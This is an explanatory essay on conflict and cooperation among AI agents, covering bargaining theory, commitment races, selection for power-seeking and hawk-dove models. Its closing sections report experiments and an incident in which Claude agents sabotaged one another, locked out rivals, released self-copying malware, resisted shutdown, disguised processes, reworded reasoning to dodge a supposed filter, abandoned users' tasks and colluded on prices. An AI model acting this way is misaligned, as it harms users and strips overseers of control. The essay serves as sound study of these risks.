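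In the earlier upgrade example, B attacked because it couldn't rely on A to keep sharing. If A visibly gave itself a strong aversion to breaking promises, B could believe A's promise to share. A would then end up with more units than it could expect from a fight, so it could prove more theorems even though it no longer cared only about theorems.

The same technique can make an agent harder to bargain with. Miller and colleagues imagine two agents that must divide $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. An agent that finds any share below 80 per cent intolerable will probably get $80, but two such agents will get nothing.

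Honesty can also harm an agent. Suppose an agent that can't lie defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker would leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, or raid the surrounding fields if it couldn't tell which it was. The agent would always announce that a strong castle was strong, so its silence would reveal a weak one. If the agent loses 100 units when the castle is destroyed and 20 when the fields are raided, it loses 50 on average. An agent known to lie loses only 20, because the attacker learns nothing from what it says and always raids the fields.

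Rivals would also worry that the change was temporary. An agent could hide a program that later restored its old goal, and it might not know whether an earlier version of itself had done so. Miller and colleagues add that reputation restrains an agent less if it can change its goals, because an agent caught breaking a promise could regain trust by altering itself again.

### Merging two goals into one

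Two agents can also bind themselves to peace by adopting the same goal, or by building a successor that pursues a weighted compromise between their goals. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance in which both give equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. Each expects to get more of what it originally wanted than it would without the alliance.

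A and B would have to choose how much weight their successor, S, gives to theorems and to proteins. In the first bargaining example, A could expect 50 units from a fight and B 30. If they divide the 20 units saved by not fighting equally, 60 units should go to A's theorems and 40 to B's proteins. But weights of 0.6 and 0.4 may not produce that split. If each unit yields one theorem or one protein model, S gets the highest score by spending all 100 units on theorems. B would get nothing, so it would do better to fight than to accept S.

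A weighted sum can work if each extra unit adds less than the one before. Suppose x units produce 10√x theorems and y units produce 10√y protein models. If S gives theorems a weight of w and models a weight of 1 − w, its best division satisfies

x/y = (w/(1 − w))²

A weight of about 0.55 on theorems then gives the 60–40 split. If A had a 75 per cent chance of winning a fight instead of 60 per cent, dividing the savings equally would give theorems 75 units, which would require a weight of about 0.63. The biologists' work would be just as valuable, but it would get less because B would be more likely to lose.

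A merger could also prevent a fight over a future shift in power, because S would keep the same weights even after an upgrade that would have strengthened A. In exchange, A and B give up their independence. Neither can direct S alone, and both might shut down once it is running. If they valued independence only as a means to their other goals, they need not mind losing it, provided they are sure that S has the agreed weights and will keep them.

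Miller and colleagues show how this can go wrong. Two allied AIs, one of them a former paperclip maximiser, share a goal that values both paperclips and thumbtacks. A third AI, which likes thumbtacks and hates paperclips, threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree, because by their shared goal the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The former paperclip maximiser ends up opposing the paperclips it was built to make. It should have insisted on a clause ruling out any later change that was worse by its original goal.

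Peace between two agents can also be bad for a third. In the earlier example of balancing, C was safer because it could join B against A. If A and B merge, C faces a successor with 80 units and no reason to care what happens to C. People who rely on AI agents to check one another's work could likewise be worse off if those agents made peace.

### The race to commit first

The power to make binding commitments can itself cause conflict. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that agents who choose actions purely for their consequences may want to bind themselves as soon as possible, before others do.

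In the earlier game of chicken, the machine crashes and both agents get nothing if both insist. If only one insists, it gets 70 units and the other agent gets 30. If A binds itself to insist and B finds out in time, B does best to give way. But B has the same reason to bind itself before A does, and if they both do it at the same time, the machine crashes.

Suppose each agent must decide whether to bind itself before seeing whether the other has. If neither does, they play the equilibrium in which each insists 40 per cent of the time and expects 42 units. If A thinks B will bind itself with probability b, A can expect 70(1 − b) units from binding itself and 30b + 42(1 − b) from waiting. These are equal when b is about 0.48, so in the equilibrium where both agents behave alike, each binds itself about 48 per cent of the time. The machine then crashes in 28 per cent of encounters, up from 16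 per cent without binding commitments, and each agent expects only 36 units.

Kokotajlo points out that an agent commits "first" if its rival learns of the commitment before making one of its own, regardless of which agent committed earlier in time. An agent that keeps thinking may find a wiser commitment, but it may also learn that a rival has already taken the better position. This pushes agents to commit while they still know little about each other.

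Even agents that want only to resist bullying can end up in conflict. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs bind themselves to punish unreasonable demands but use different definitions of a fair division. The Nash bargaining solution picks the division that makes the product of the two agents' gains as large as possible. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, A can use all of them, B can use at most 60, and neither gets anything without a deal. The Nash solution gives each agent 50 units, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 62.5 and B 37.5. If A insists on 62.5 and B on 50, their demands add up to 112.5 units, and each will punish the other's demand as unreasonable.

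Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents might not foresee such disasters, because they may have to commit before they have thought enough. He isn't reassured that people seldom carry out ruinous threats, because an AI might bind itself simply by changing its code and might be harder to retaliate against. However, he isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem. They depend on agents being able to bind themselves irrevocably before they can negotiate. If the data centre's operator could cancel any commitment, A would gain little by rushing.

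The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed a solution, but its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author still thinks the method might prevent a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster. *Boomerang*, a protocol for avoiding some commitment races, delays the point at which any commitment becomes binding. After the delay, each agent can confirm or withdraw its commitment, depending on what the others have decided. If A and B had both committed to insist, they could notice the conflict then, but they would still have to settle which of them should withdraw. An agent able to bind itself immediately might also refuse to take part.

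### Making a clash less costly

The operator could offer to toss a coin for the priority slot, which would give A and B an average of 50 units each, compared with 42 in the equilibrium where both insist at random. But if each expects the other to give way, each expects 70 units and turns the offer down. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) poses a similar puzzle, in which someone must decide whether Alice and Bob should play chicken or receive $5 each, and the better choice depends on how they would play.

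A *safe Pareto improvement*, a concept introduced by Oesterheld and Conitzer, avoids this question. It changes a game so that every player does at least as well as they would have in the original, however it would have been played. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of chicken, shown here with A and B as the players.

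| | B insists | B gives way | B concedes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A insists | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| A gives way | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

B never concedes, because it always does better by giving way. Yet conceding produces the largest total. The agents can use that total by agreeing to play on paper first. Each writes down "insist" or "give way", and they reveal their choices together. They bind themselves beforehand to turn the written choices into these payoffs:

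| | B writes "insist" | B writes "give way" |
|---|---|---|
| A writes "insist" | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| A writes "give way" | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

If A writes "insist" and B writes "give way", B concedes everything and A gives B 3 of its own 8. If both write "insist", they hold a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance of a real clash, and otherwise both give way.

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This rescaling doesn't change which gambles an agent prefers, so an agent that would have insisted in the original game has the same reason to write "insist". No outcome is worse for either agent than the one it replaces, so A and B can accept the change even if each is convinced that it would have won.

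This reasoning assumes that agents never choose an action when a different one would be better whatever the other agent does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) state the second assumption formally in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*. It may not hold for language-model agents, which might be bolder in a hypothetical game than in a contest they believe is real. The agents must also be able to make binding joint commitments and, in this example, to pay each other.

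Making a clash less damaging can leave both agents worse off. Suppose A and B agree that if both insist in the original game of chicken, each will get 30 units instead of nothing. Insisting is then never worse than giving way, so both may always insist and get 30 units instead of an average of 42. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that renegotiate when their original choices would clash. Such programs help A and B only if expecting to renegotiate doesn't make their original demands more aggressive.

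A and B can't create a safe improvement to the original game by themselves, because every outcome except the crash already uses all 100 units. But Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 paper shows that an outsider can make one possible in almost any game whose total payoff varies. Suppose A and B play on paper and promise all 100 units to a buyer if both write "insist". If that happens 16 per cent of the time, the promise is worth 16 units on average, and the buyer might pay each agent 8 units for it in advance. Each agent then has 8 more units in every case, so its incentives don't change, but the machine never crashes. The buyer would need to be sure that A and B hadn't secretly agreed to avoid both writing "insist".

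### Commitments inside neural networks

Most of these schemes assume that an agent's code shows what it will do. A language model consists mainly of billions of numerical weights, which a computer can copy exactly but nobody can read as a list of rules. The simple test for identical code still works in principle, since two agents can compare their weights without understanding them. But even if A and B run on the same model, they have different instructions, which also affect what they do.

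A could instead run a copy of B in simulated encounters. If the copy never attacked in 300 independent trials, A could be about 95 per cent confident that B would attack in fewer than 1 per cent of similar situations. This inference fails if B can recognise a simulation or if the real encounter is unlike the trials. A would also need proof that the copy was the same agent that controlled B's account. DiGiovanni and Clifton believe that neural networks could replace some parts of their programs, but doubt that separately trained agents could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that requiring agents to reveal their strategies or their models' source code may be impractical.

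Language models can avoid part of this problem by writing short programs to act for them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models understand such programs. They gave 12 models 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time with comments and informative class names removed, and 84 per cent of the time with every name in the code replaced by a random string. These results are encouraging, but the strategies came from an existing library, and nobody had written them to deceive a reader.

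The researchers then had agents based on Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, write programs to play against each other. They told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive when it helped. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds, and between matches each agent could see its opponent's previous code and then rewrite its own program. The agents told to deceive used feints, but didn't do much better than their opponents. Those told to avoid exploitation lost only a moderate amount of payoff to the other types.

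The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and much less after that. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved towards simple programs that answered cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from repetition, which can sustain it even when no agent reads another's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier study in which transparent agents trained by reinforcement learning did not settle into cooperation.

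The agents in this experiment saw each other's code in full, and the rules required them to act through it. An agent in a data centre, however, could publish a peaceful program and then use another account to take capacity. A and B could let a short program divide the machine, and both could probably read it well enough to agree on its terms. But it would bind them only if neither could change it or get processors another way.

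## Whether competition selects for power-seeking agents

The arguments so far mostly assume agents that can work out what power would do for them. Selection could make power-seeking agents common even if none of them reasoned about power. Suppose 1 per cent of agents habitually reserve more capacity than their tasks need. They finish slightly more work, so customers order 11 copies of them for every 10 copies of an ordinary agent. If this advantage lasts, the hoarders will make up about half the population after 48 generations, even if nobody wants hoarding or knows about it. That would take four years if customers replaced their agents every month, or two days if a program replaced them every hour.

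### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects a process like this to shape AI. He starts from three conditions for natural selection, which the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

1. Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
2. Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones.
3. Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

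These conditions don't require genes, and Hendrycks argues that AI development meets all three. Companies, armies and private users want agents for different jobs, so there will be many kinds. Developers reuse designs, data and training environments, so new systems resemble old ones even when trained from scratch. And people copy or imitate some systems more than others.

He then asks which traits would spread. Usefulness is one, but merely seeming useful may work too. A company is less likely to switch off an agent that it has built into its daily operations than one it can easily remove. An agent with more resources can do more for its owner, who then has a reason to keep it. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", and will do better whenever it can benefit from a crime without being detected.

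Firms that refuse to use such agents may lose business to competitors that use them. Hendrycks expects this pressure to weaken safety measures, which would give selection more influence over which agents survive. He concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish, meaning that they spread their own information, often in ways that harm others. They need not intend this. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, has no malice towards the ant it infects, but it makes the ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it.

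Hendrycks's argument is mainly about the danger AIs pose to humans, and less directly about rivalry between AIs. He calls an agent selfish if it is not altruistic towards people, even if it is altruistic towards other AIs. He thinks AIs might well cooperate with one another, though he warns that unchecked evolution could leave them "locked in perpetual conflict". He also doesn't equate selfishness with seeking power. Selection favours whatever gets an agent copied, and seeking power is only sometimes the best way to do that. An agent may spread faster by giving resources to its offspring, or even by sacrificing itself for them.

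### Breeders and their animals

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets them too, but breeders often kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from reproducing, and many breeds have become meek and obedient as a result. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that definition, AI systems are domesticated, since developers decide which ones to build, release and discard. Competition between firms need not change this. Airlines, for example, compete partly on safety, and flying has become much safer. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that people select AI for usefulness, which makes it the opposite of selfish or competitive.

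But an agent can be useful to its owner and dangerous to everyone else. Boudry and Friederich mention fighting dogs, which people have bred to be vicious towards other animals or strangers. In the data centre, the mathematicians might be pleased with an agent that obeys them completely and takes every processor it can from the biologists. Domestication is therefore a better reply to the fear that AIs will turn on their owners than to the fear of rivalry between AIs with different owners.

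Hendrycks anticipated the reply about breeding and argues that people who choose AI systems are often not free to choose the ones they would like. If one firm selects for restraint, its agents may become less competitive, and another firm can build agents without that restraint. Agents are also hard to remove once a business depends on them, and training against selfish behaviour may teach an agent to hide that behaviour. He therefore sees little point in separating artificial from natural selection.

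Boudry and Friederich object that this changes the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through the argument. Lewontin's conditions cover both dog breeding and life in the wild, but the prediction of selfishness comes only from the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed. They add that an agent that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. For selection to produce selfishness gradually, each generation would have to become a little more selfish without its developers noticing and responding, and Boudry and Friederich have seen no good reason to expect that.

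Darwin described a case between these two that he called unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without meaning to. The hoarding agents spread this way, because customers choose them deliberately but for reasons other than the hoarding.

Whether developers could stop such a habit from spreading depends on how fast they remove it. The *Price equation*, which Hendrycks cites as evidence that selection doesn't depend on biology, separates the two effects:

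change in average trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the trait, set to 1 for a hoarder and 0 for any other agent, so its average is the share of hoarders. The number of copies an agent leaves is w, and its average is w̄. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is larger the more copies hoarders leave relative to other agents. E is an average over all agents, and Δz is the difference in the trait between an agent and its copies, which can arise when developers retrain the copies.

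When half the agents are hoarders, their 10 per cent advantage raises their share by about 2.4 percentage points per generation. If developers find and remove the habit in 5 per cent of the hoarders' copies, this lowers the share by about 2.6 points, and the share eventually settles at 45 per cent. If developers catch more than about 9 per cent of the copies, hoarding dies out. Developers can therefore eliminate a habit that gives a modest advantage by catching a small fraction of the copies, provided that they know what to look for. Hendrycks's point about competition still applies, because a firm that doesn't retrain its agents keeps the advantage.

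Both sides agree that the danger would be much greater if AI systems copied themselves without human control, which Boudry and Friederich call going feral. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry make a similar distinction in a 2026 paper, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. In their "breeder" scenarios, humans decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in open environments. Boudry argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that ecosystem scenarios are further away than Müller and his colleagues suggest. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective protection against serious harm. That principle gives a reason to prepare for feral AI even without evidence that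 it is close. Rana and Singh point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026) that regulators would also need a measurable way to tell when a system had become able to evolve.

### Hawks and doves

Even where selection rewards fighting, fighters may not take over, because the more common they become, the more often they meet each other. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price, after whom the Price equation is named, introduced a model of this in 1973. In the *hawk–dove game*, two animals meet over a prize. Hawks fight until one of them is injured. Doves share with other doves and retreat from hawks. With a prize of 40 and an injury cost of 100, the average payoffs to the animal on the left are:

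| | Meets a hawk | Meets a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −30 | 40 |
| Dove | 0 | 20 |

When two hawks fight, each has an even chance of winning the prize (40) or being injured (−100), so each averages (40 − 100)/2 = −30. The payoffs represent reproductive success or, for software, how many extra copies an agent leaves.

If h is the share of hawks in the population, a hawk averages 40 − 70h and a dove 20 − 20h. These are equal when h is 40 per cent. If only 20 per cent are hawks, a hawk averages 26 and a dove 16, so hawks become more common. If 60 per cent are hawks, a hawk averages −2 and a dove 8, so hawks become rarer. At the stable share of 40 per cent, 16 per cent of encounters are fights and everyone averages 12, although a population of only doves would average 20. The 40 and 16 per cent match the figures in the earlier game of chicken, but here each animal can always behave the same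 way, and the 40 per cent is the share of hawks in the population.

As long as the prize is smaller than the cost of injury, the stable share of hawks is the prize divided by the cost. If the prize rises to 120, a hawk averages 10 against another hawk, while a dove gets nothing against a hawk. Against a dove, a hawk gets 120, which is more than the 60 it would get by sharing. Hawks now do better whoever they meet, so they take over the population. Every animal then averages 10, although all would have averaged 60 by sharing. The game has become a prisoner's dilemma, and selection leads to this outcome without any animal choosing it.

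Hawks could be more common among software agents than among animals, because an agent that loses a fight can often restart from a backup. Halving the loss from injury, from 100 to 50, while the prize stays at 40 doubles the share of hawks to 80 per cent. Fights then occur in 64 per cent of encounters, and the average payoff falls from 12 to 4. Backups made peace easier in the security dilemma, because a peaceful agent had less to fear from a surprise attack, but here they make fighting more common because the attacker has less to lose. An operator can make hawks rarer by penalising fights. If a penalty raises the loss to 400, the share of hawks falls to 10 per cent.

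### When harming a rival pays

In the hawk-dove game, a hawk fights to win the prize. Clifton warned that keeping the agents that score highest relative to their opponents can also reward spite, even when harming an opponent leaves the spiteful agent worse off.

Suppose agents A and B can each finish 50 tasks, and a developer keeps whichever finishes more. A gives up 5 tasks to corrupt B's files, which prevents B from finishing 15. A then finishes 45 tasks and B finishes 35. A has done worse than it could have, but the developer copies A and discards B, so the habit of sabotage spreads.

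The benefit of sabotage shrinks as the number of rivals grows. If the developer compares A with the average of its rivals, sabotaging one of three rivals lowers that average by 5 tasks, which only offsets the 5 that A gave up. With more than three rivals, sabotaging one leaves A worse off. An attack that harms all of them at once, such as corrupting a shared database, can benefit A in a group of any size.

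The hostile A described earlier, which tried to maximize its own output minus k times B's, would give up 5 tasks to reduce B's output by 15 if k were above one-third. Selecting whichever of the two agents completes more tasks rewards the same choices as setting k to 1.

Ranking agents isn't enough to cause spite, because an agent also needs a way to affect its rivals' scores. Many developers train language models by generating several answers to the same question and reinforcing those that beat the group's average. The model writes each answer separately, so no answer can make another worse. The same is true when customers test agents one at a time and buy the best. Spite becomes possible in tournaments where agents meet in a shared environment, and in workplaces where a manager ranks agents that can edit each other's files. Developers can remove the incentive by scoring each agent against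 a fixed standard, or the opportunity by testing agents separately.

### Programs that evolved to compete

Around 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray let programs evolve in a simulated computer called Tierra. He started with one program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. Copying errors produced variants, which competed for memory and processor time. When the memory filled, the system removed old and faulty programs.

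Parasites soon appeared. One kind had only 45 instructions and lacked the code for copying, so it ran a neighbour's copying code. It could reproduce faster because it was shorter, but it needed hosts nearby. Some hosts then evolved resistance, and later hosts used the parasites' processor time to copy themselves. Ray had not rewarded any of this, but the rules of the system shaped it. A program could run its neighbours' code but not overwrite it, so programs exploited their neighbours by using their code rather than destroying it.

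Programs in *Core War*, a game from 1984, can destroy each other. Players write programs called warriors, which share a circular memory of typically 8,000 cells and take turns to execute instructions. A warrior can write an instruction into an opponent's path that stops whichever process runs it. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, to evolve warriors in rounds:

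1. The researchers start with a single warrior.
2. The language model writes new warriors and modifies existing ones. A search program keeps the best warrior of each behavioural type, so that one early success doesn't crowd out other approaches.
3. The round's champion joins the list of opponents for the next round. Earlier champions don't change.

The warriors still running at each moment share a fixed reward. If two warriors both last the whole battle, each scores 1. If one crashes halfway, it scores 0.5 and the survivor scores 1.5. Each warrior therefore benefits from an opponent's death as well as from its own survival.

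Warriors that the model wrote without evolution beat an average of 1.7 per cent of human-designed warriors. The researchers also evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human designs. Together, these evolved warriors could beat or tie 96.3 per cent of the designs, but a typical one could beat or tie only 27.9 per cent because it had specialised against one opponent.

The researchers then ran many rounds from each of 96 starting warriors. The champions gradually performed better against human-designed warriors they had never faced. Champions from different runs also came to behave more alike, although their code remained just as varied. Kumar and colleagues compare this convergence to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. It was weak and appeared only when the researchers combined many runs. The most successful warriors tended to split into many processes, and an opponent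 had to stop all of them. This fits Hendrycks's expectation that hard-to-remove variants will persist.

Competition didn't always produce steady improvement. When each new warrior trained only against the latest champion, the lineage often contained loops in which one warrior beat a second, the second beat a third, and the third beat the first. Training against up to ten earlier champions reduced the number of loops by 77 per cent.

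Nobody rewarded exploitation in Tierra, so Tierra is better evidence than the Core War experiment that exploitation can arise unprompted. In Core War, the researchers rewarded warriors for outliving their opponents and gave them no way to trade, share or leave. The experiment shows what effective aggression looks like and how quickly a language model can help find it, but it doesn't show that agents doing other work would become aggressive.

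### How competitors come to coexist

Many species that compete for the same resources rarely fight over them. Living species are a biased sample, because competitors that lost completely are gone. Grey squirrels, for example, have replaced red squirrels in most of England since people introduced them in the nineteenth century. Even so, stable coexistence is common, and some of its causes may apply to software more than others.

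Some competitors avoid each other by specialising. In the 1950s the ecologist Robert MacArthur found that five species of warbler in the same spruce forests fed mostly in different parts of the trees. The standard model of competition between species explains how this helps them coexist. Suppose a data centre could support 100 copies of agent A or 100 copies of agent B. If each copy of B takes half as much from A's copies as another copy of A would, and vice versa, the two can coexist at about 67 copies each. If each copy takes more from the other kind than from its own, one kind will drive out the other.

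AI agents may find it harder than warblers do to specialise in different resources, since almost all of them can use the same processors and money. They can specialise more easily by serving different customers. If mathematicians pay only for theorems and biologists only for protein models, an agent that sells theorems and an agent that sells protein models can't replace each other, even though both buy processor time in the same market.

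Other competitors respect ownership. In the hawk–dove game, an animal could fight like a hawk if it reached the prize first and give way like a dove if it came second. If everyone does this, nobody gets hurt and each averages 20. A dove that enters this population averages 10, and a hawk averages only 5 because it fights an owner half the time. The convention is therefore stable, as long as the harm from an injury exceeds the value of the prize. Software agents could follow it easily, since a scheduler can record who reserved a processor first. But easy recovery from injury would undermine it, just as it increases the number of hawks.

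Competitors sometimes coexist because something else holds back the strongest. In the 1960s the ecologist Robert Paine removed starfish from a stretch of shore in Washington state, and the mussels the starfish had been eating crowded out many other species. An operator that caps each agent's capacity has an effect similar to that of the starfish. Weaker agents can largely ignore the strongest, but only while the cap holds.

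Competitors can also become partners. Mitochondria, which supply energy to human cells, descend from free-living bacteria. They now pass from parent to offspring inside the cells they serve, so their success depends on their hosts' success. Two agents would have similar ties if a developer sold them as a package and kept or dropped them together. Partnerships between independent agents may be less durable than those in nature, where partners usually can't copy each other's abilities. Boudry and Friederich note that AI improvements pass freely between lineages. Once an agent has copied its partner's skill, it may have less reason to keep that partner.

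Copies of the same agent have the strongest reason to cooperate. Biologists expect helping relatives to spread when the relative's gain, multiplied by how closely related the two are, exceeds the helper's loss. Identical copies have a relatedness of 1, so helping can spread whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses. Hendrycks expects kinship to make AIs favour their own kind, but he notes that groups whose members help each other can be vicious towards outsiders, as chimpanzee troops are. Copies of A might therefore share processors generously among themselves and together crowd out B.

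## Experiments with incompatible tasks and threatened replacement

Copies of one model don't always help each other, however. On 13 August 2026, Anthropic published a series of experiments on groups of its Claude agents. In the main experiment, the copies turned against each other.

### Three agents and one program

In the experiment with contradictory instructions mentioned at the start, each of three agents had its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and could change a Python program on a fourth. One agent had to rewrite the program in Rust, another in TypeScript and the third in Go. They could not all succeed, and at first none knew that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes with each of several Claude models, and the three agents in an episode were always copies of the same model.

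Every model soon treated the interference as deliberate. The agents stopped each other's programs, blocked each other's accounts and disguised their own work, and some released malware that copied itself. They were wrong at first, since each agent was only following its instructions, but the sabotage then gave all of them good reason to believe the interference was deliberate.

An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. Some episodes never settled. Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, reached a truce in 98 per cent of its 120 episodes. Most episodes with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. According to the blog of the company Hyrax, 61 per cent of Sonnet 4.6's episodes and 60 per cent of Opus 4.6's ended by force. Episodes with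 Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

Truces were common, but some came only after fighting. Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, often locked the others out first and made peace afterwards, much as the theory of first strikes would predict when one command can disable a rival. In one episode, Mythos Preview considered removing the other agents' access, and weighed the possible harm to real colleagues against an endless conflict that would leave the program unusable.

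An agent that has locked out its rivals has no need to make peace, so if it restores their access, that is better evidence of restraint than a truce between agents that can't beat each other. But this peace depends on the winner's goodwill, and the lockout may do damage before the winner reconsiders.

The agents that made peace usually did so after realising that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They left apologies alongside the code, removed their sabotage and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote "I behaved badly" and added that its peers had shown integrity. Anthropic suspects that success depends partly on whether a model considers what the others are thinking, which Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do.

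Learning about the others' instructions removed the suspicion but not the incompatibility. Somebody still had to choose a language.

### Settling the matter by a contest

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents proposed a tournament to choose the language themselves. They would measure how well the program performed in each language, and the winning agent would keep the program. The Rust agent expected Rust to do well on this test and described its own proposal as "self-serving but genuinely principled". It also reminded itself not to look as if it was picking a measure that favoured Rust. The other two agents accepted the contest, lost and handed over the program.

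This resembles Fearon's solution for a prize that rivals can't divide, except that the Rust agent had biased the lottery. Powell warned that the loser of a lottery may still prefer to fight. Here the losers kept to the result, although they apparently had the same means of sabotage as before. An agent that cared only about getting its own version into use would have gone back to fighting, so the losers must have given some weight to other things, such as keeping an agreement or leaving a program that worked. That supports Thorstad's point that agents have several goals at once.

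The agents could also disagree about which measure to use. If the Rust agent had insisted on speed and the TypeScript agent on ease of maintenance, each could have called its own test fair, like the two AIs with different definitions of a fair division.

To end the conflict, two of the agents gave up the tasks their users had set, without anyone consulting those users. Anthropic treats this as an example of how greater autonomy can reduce human oversight. The agents that called for a human also stopped fighting, but they left the decision to someone who could find out why the instructions conflicted.

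### An accident at Anthropic

According to the study, behaviour in real-world deployment inspired the test, but the study does not identify that behaviour. A likely source is an incident in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with added safeguards against misuse. While monitoring its internal traffic, the company found that a faulty set-up had sometimes started several Mythos 5 agents in the same directory. Each had mathematics problems to solve, but they shared files, tools and a limit on requests. Many shut down the others and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some disguised their processes or launched decoys.

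This case resembles that of A and B more closely than the laboratory test does. Nobody had given the agents incompatible tasks, and one agent's solution to a problem didn't prevent another from finding its own. They interfered with each other because they were using the same limited resources. The incident also involved Mythos 5, the model that later made peace in 98 per cent of test episodes, so a good record in the test doesn't guarantee peace in a messier setting. But Anthropic observed only one such incident in its monitoring and describes the behaviour as very rare.

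Some of the agents changed their vocabulary to evade a filter that didn't exist. They thought an automatic safeguard had stopped them because of certain words in their reasoning, and they may not have been thinking about rivals at all.

### Rivalry or persistence

An agent that stops a duplicate process may be defending its place, or it may be removing what it takes for a leftover, as an engineer would. The August test is ambiguous in the same way. Agents in such tests receive a task and keep working until they finish or get stuck, so an agent may attack whatever undoes its work without having any particular attitude to other agents. The models' written reasoning mentions peers and colleagues, which is some evidence of motive, but such reasoning doesn't always accurately explain why a model acts.

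A further experiment could help distinguish persistence at a task from rivalry. Researchers could replace the two rivals with a broken script that overwrites the agent's files just as often. If the agent fought the script as hard as it fought other agents, its conduct would be persistence at a task. If it fought harder against agents, or tried to disable them before they had done anything, that would be better evidence of rivalry. The distinction matters for predicting behaviour, though it hardly matters to the owner of a wrecked program. A merely persistent agent should stop fighting once nothing blocks its task, while an agent that seeks security might go on to weaken rivals that could block it later.

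The test also can't show how often agents would come into conflict when left to themselves, because the researchers chose goals that were bound to clash. They gave the agents broad permissions, too. Mythos Preview noted in its reasoning that it had full administrator rights, and few of the lockouts would have been possible without them. The agents in each episode were copies of one model, so they were likely to misread the situation in the same way. In a group that mixed models from several companies, the agents might understand each other less well, or one of them might pause to ask a question.

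Hyrax takes the results as a warning to teams that run several coding agents at once. No outside group appears to have published a replication.

### A jammed queue and a fixed price

In another experiment in the study, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

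An agent might do this to get more of a shared resource. Suppose ten agents share a queue that picks requests at random. If nine of them send one request a second and the tenth sends 30, the tenth gets about 77 per cent of the places. If all ten send 30, each gets 10 per cent, the same as if they had all sent one, but the system has to sort through 300 requests a second instead of ten. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the earlier TCP example.

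The agents avoided a similar contest when they were setting prices. The researchers put between three and eight agents in a market where all paid the same wholesale price and each had to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, sellers undercut each other until almost no profit is left. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One pointed out in the first round that a price war would only reduce everyone's margin, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

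The sellers could see what the others charged and respond in the next round, while the agents in the queue had no comparable way to reach an understanding. Anthropic suggests that a shared forum might prevent such jams, depending on the agents' instructions and how inclined the model is to cooperate. But communication isn't always enough. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could communicate all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards.

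That result reflects how alike the agents were. In an early trial of another experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branches the same name. In a third experiment, agents could each build anything impressive, and more than half chose one of the same two kinds of program. This suggests that agents may compete for reasons that have little to do with power. Copies of one model may choose the same processor or supplier because they have the same habits, even when other options would serve them just as well.

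### Working together and taking each other's word

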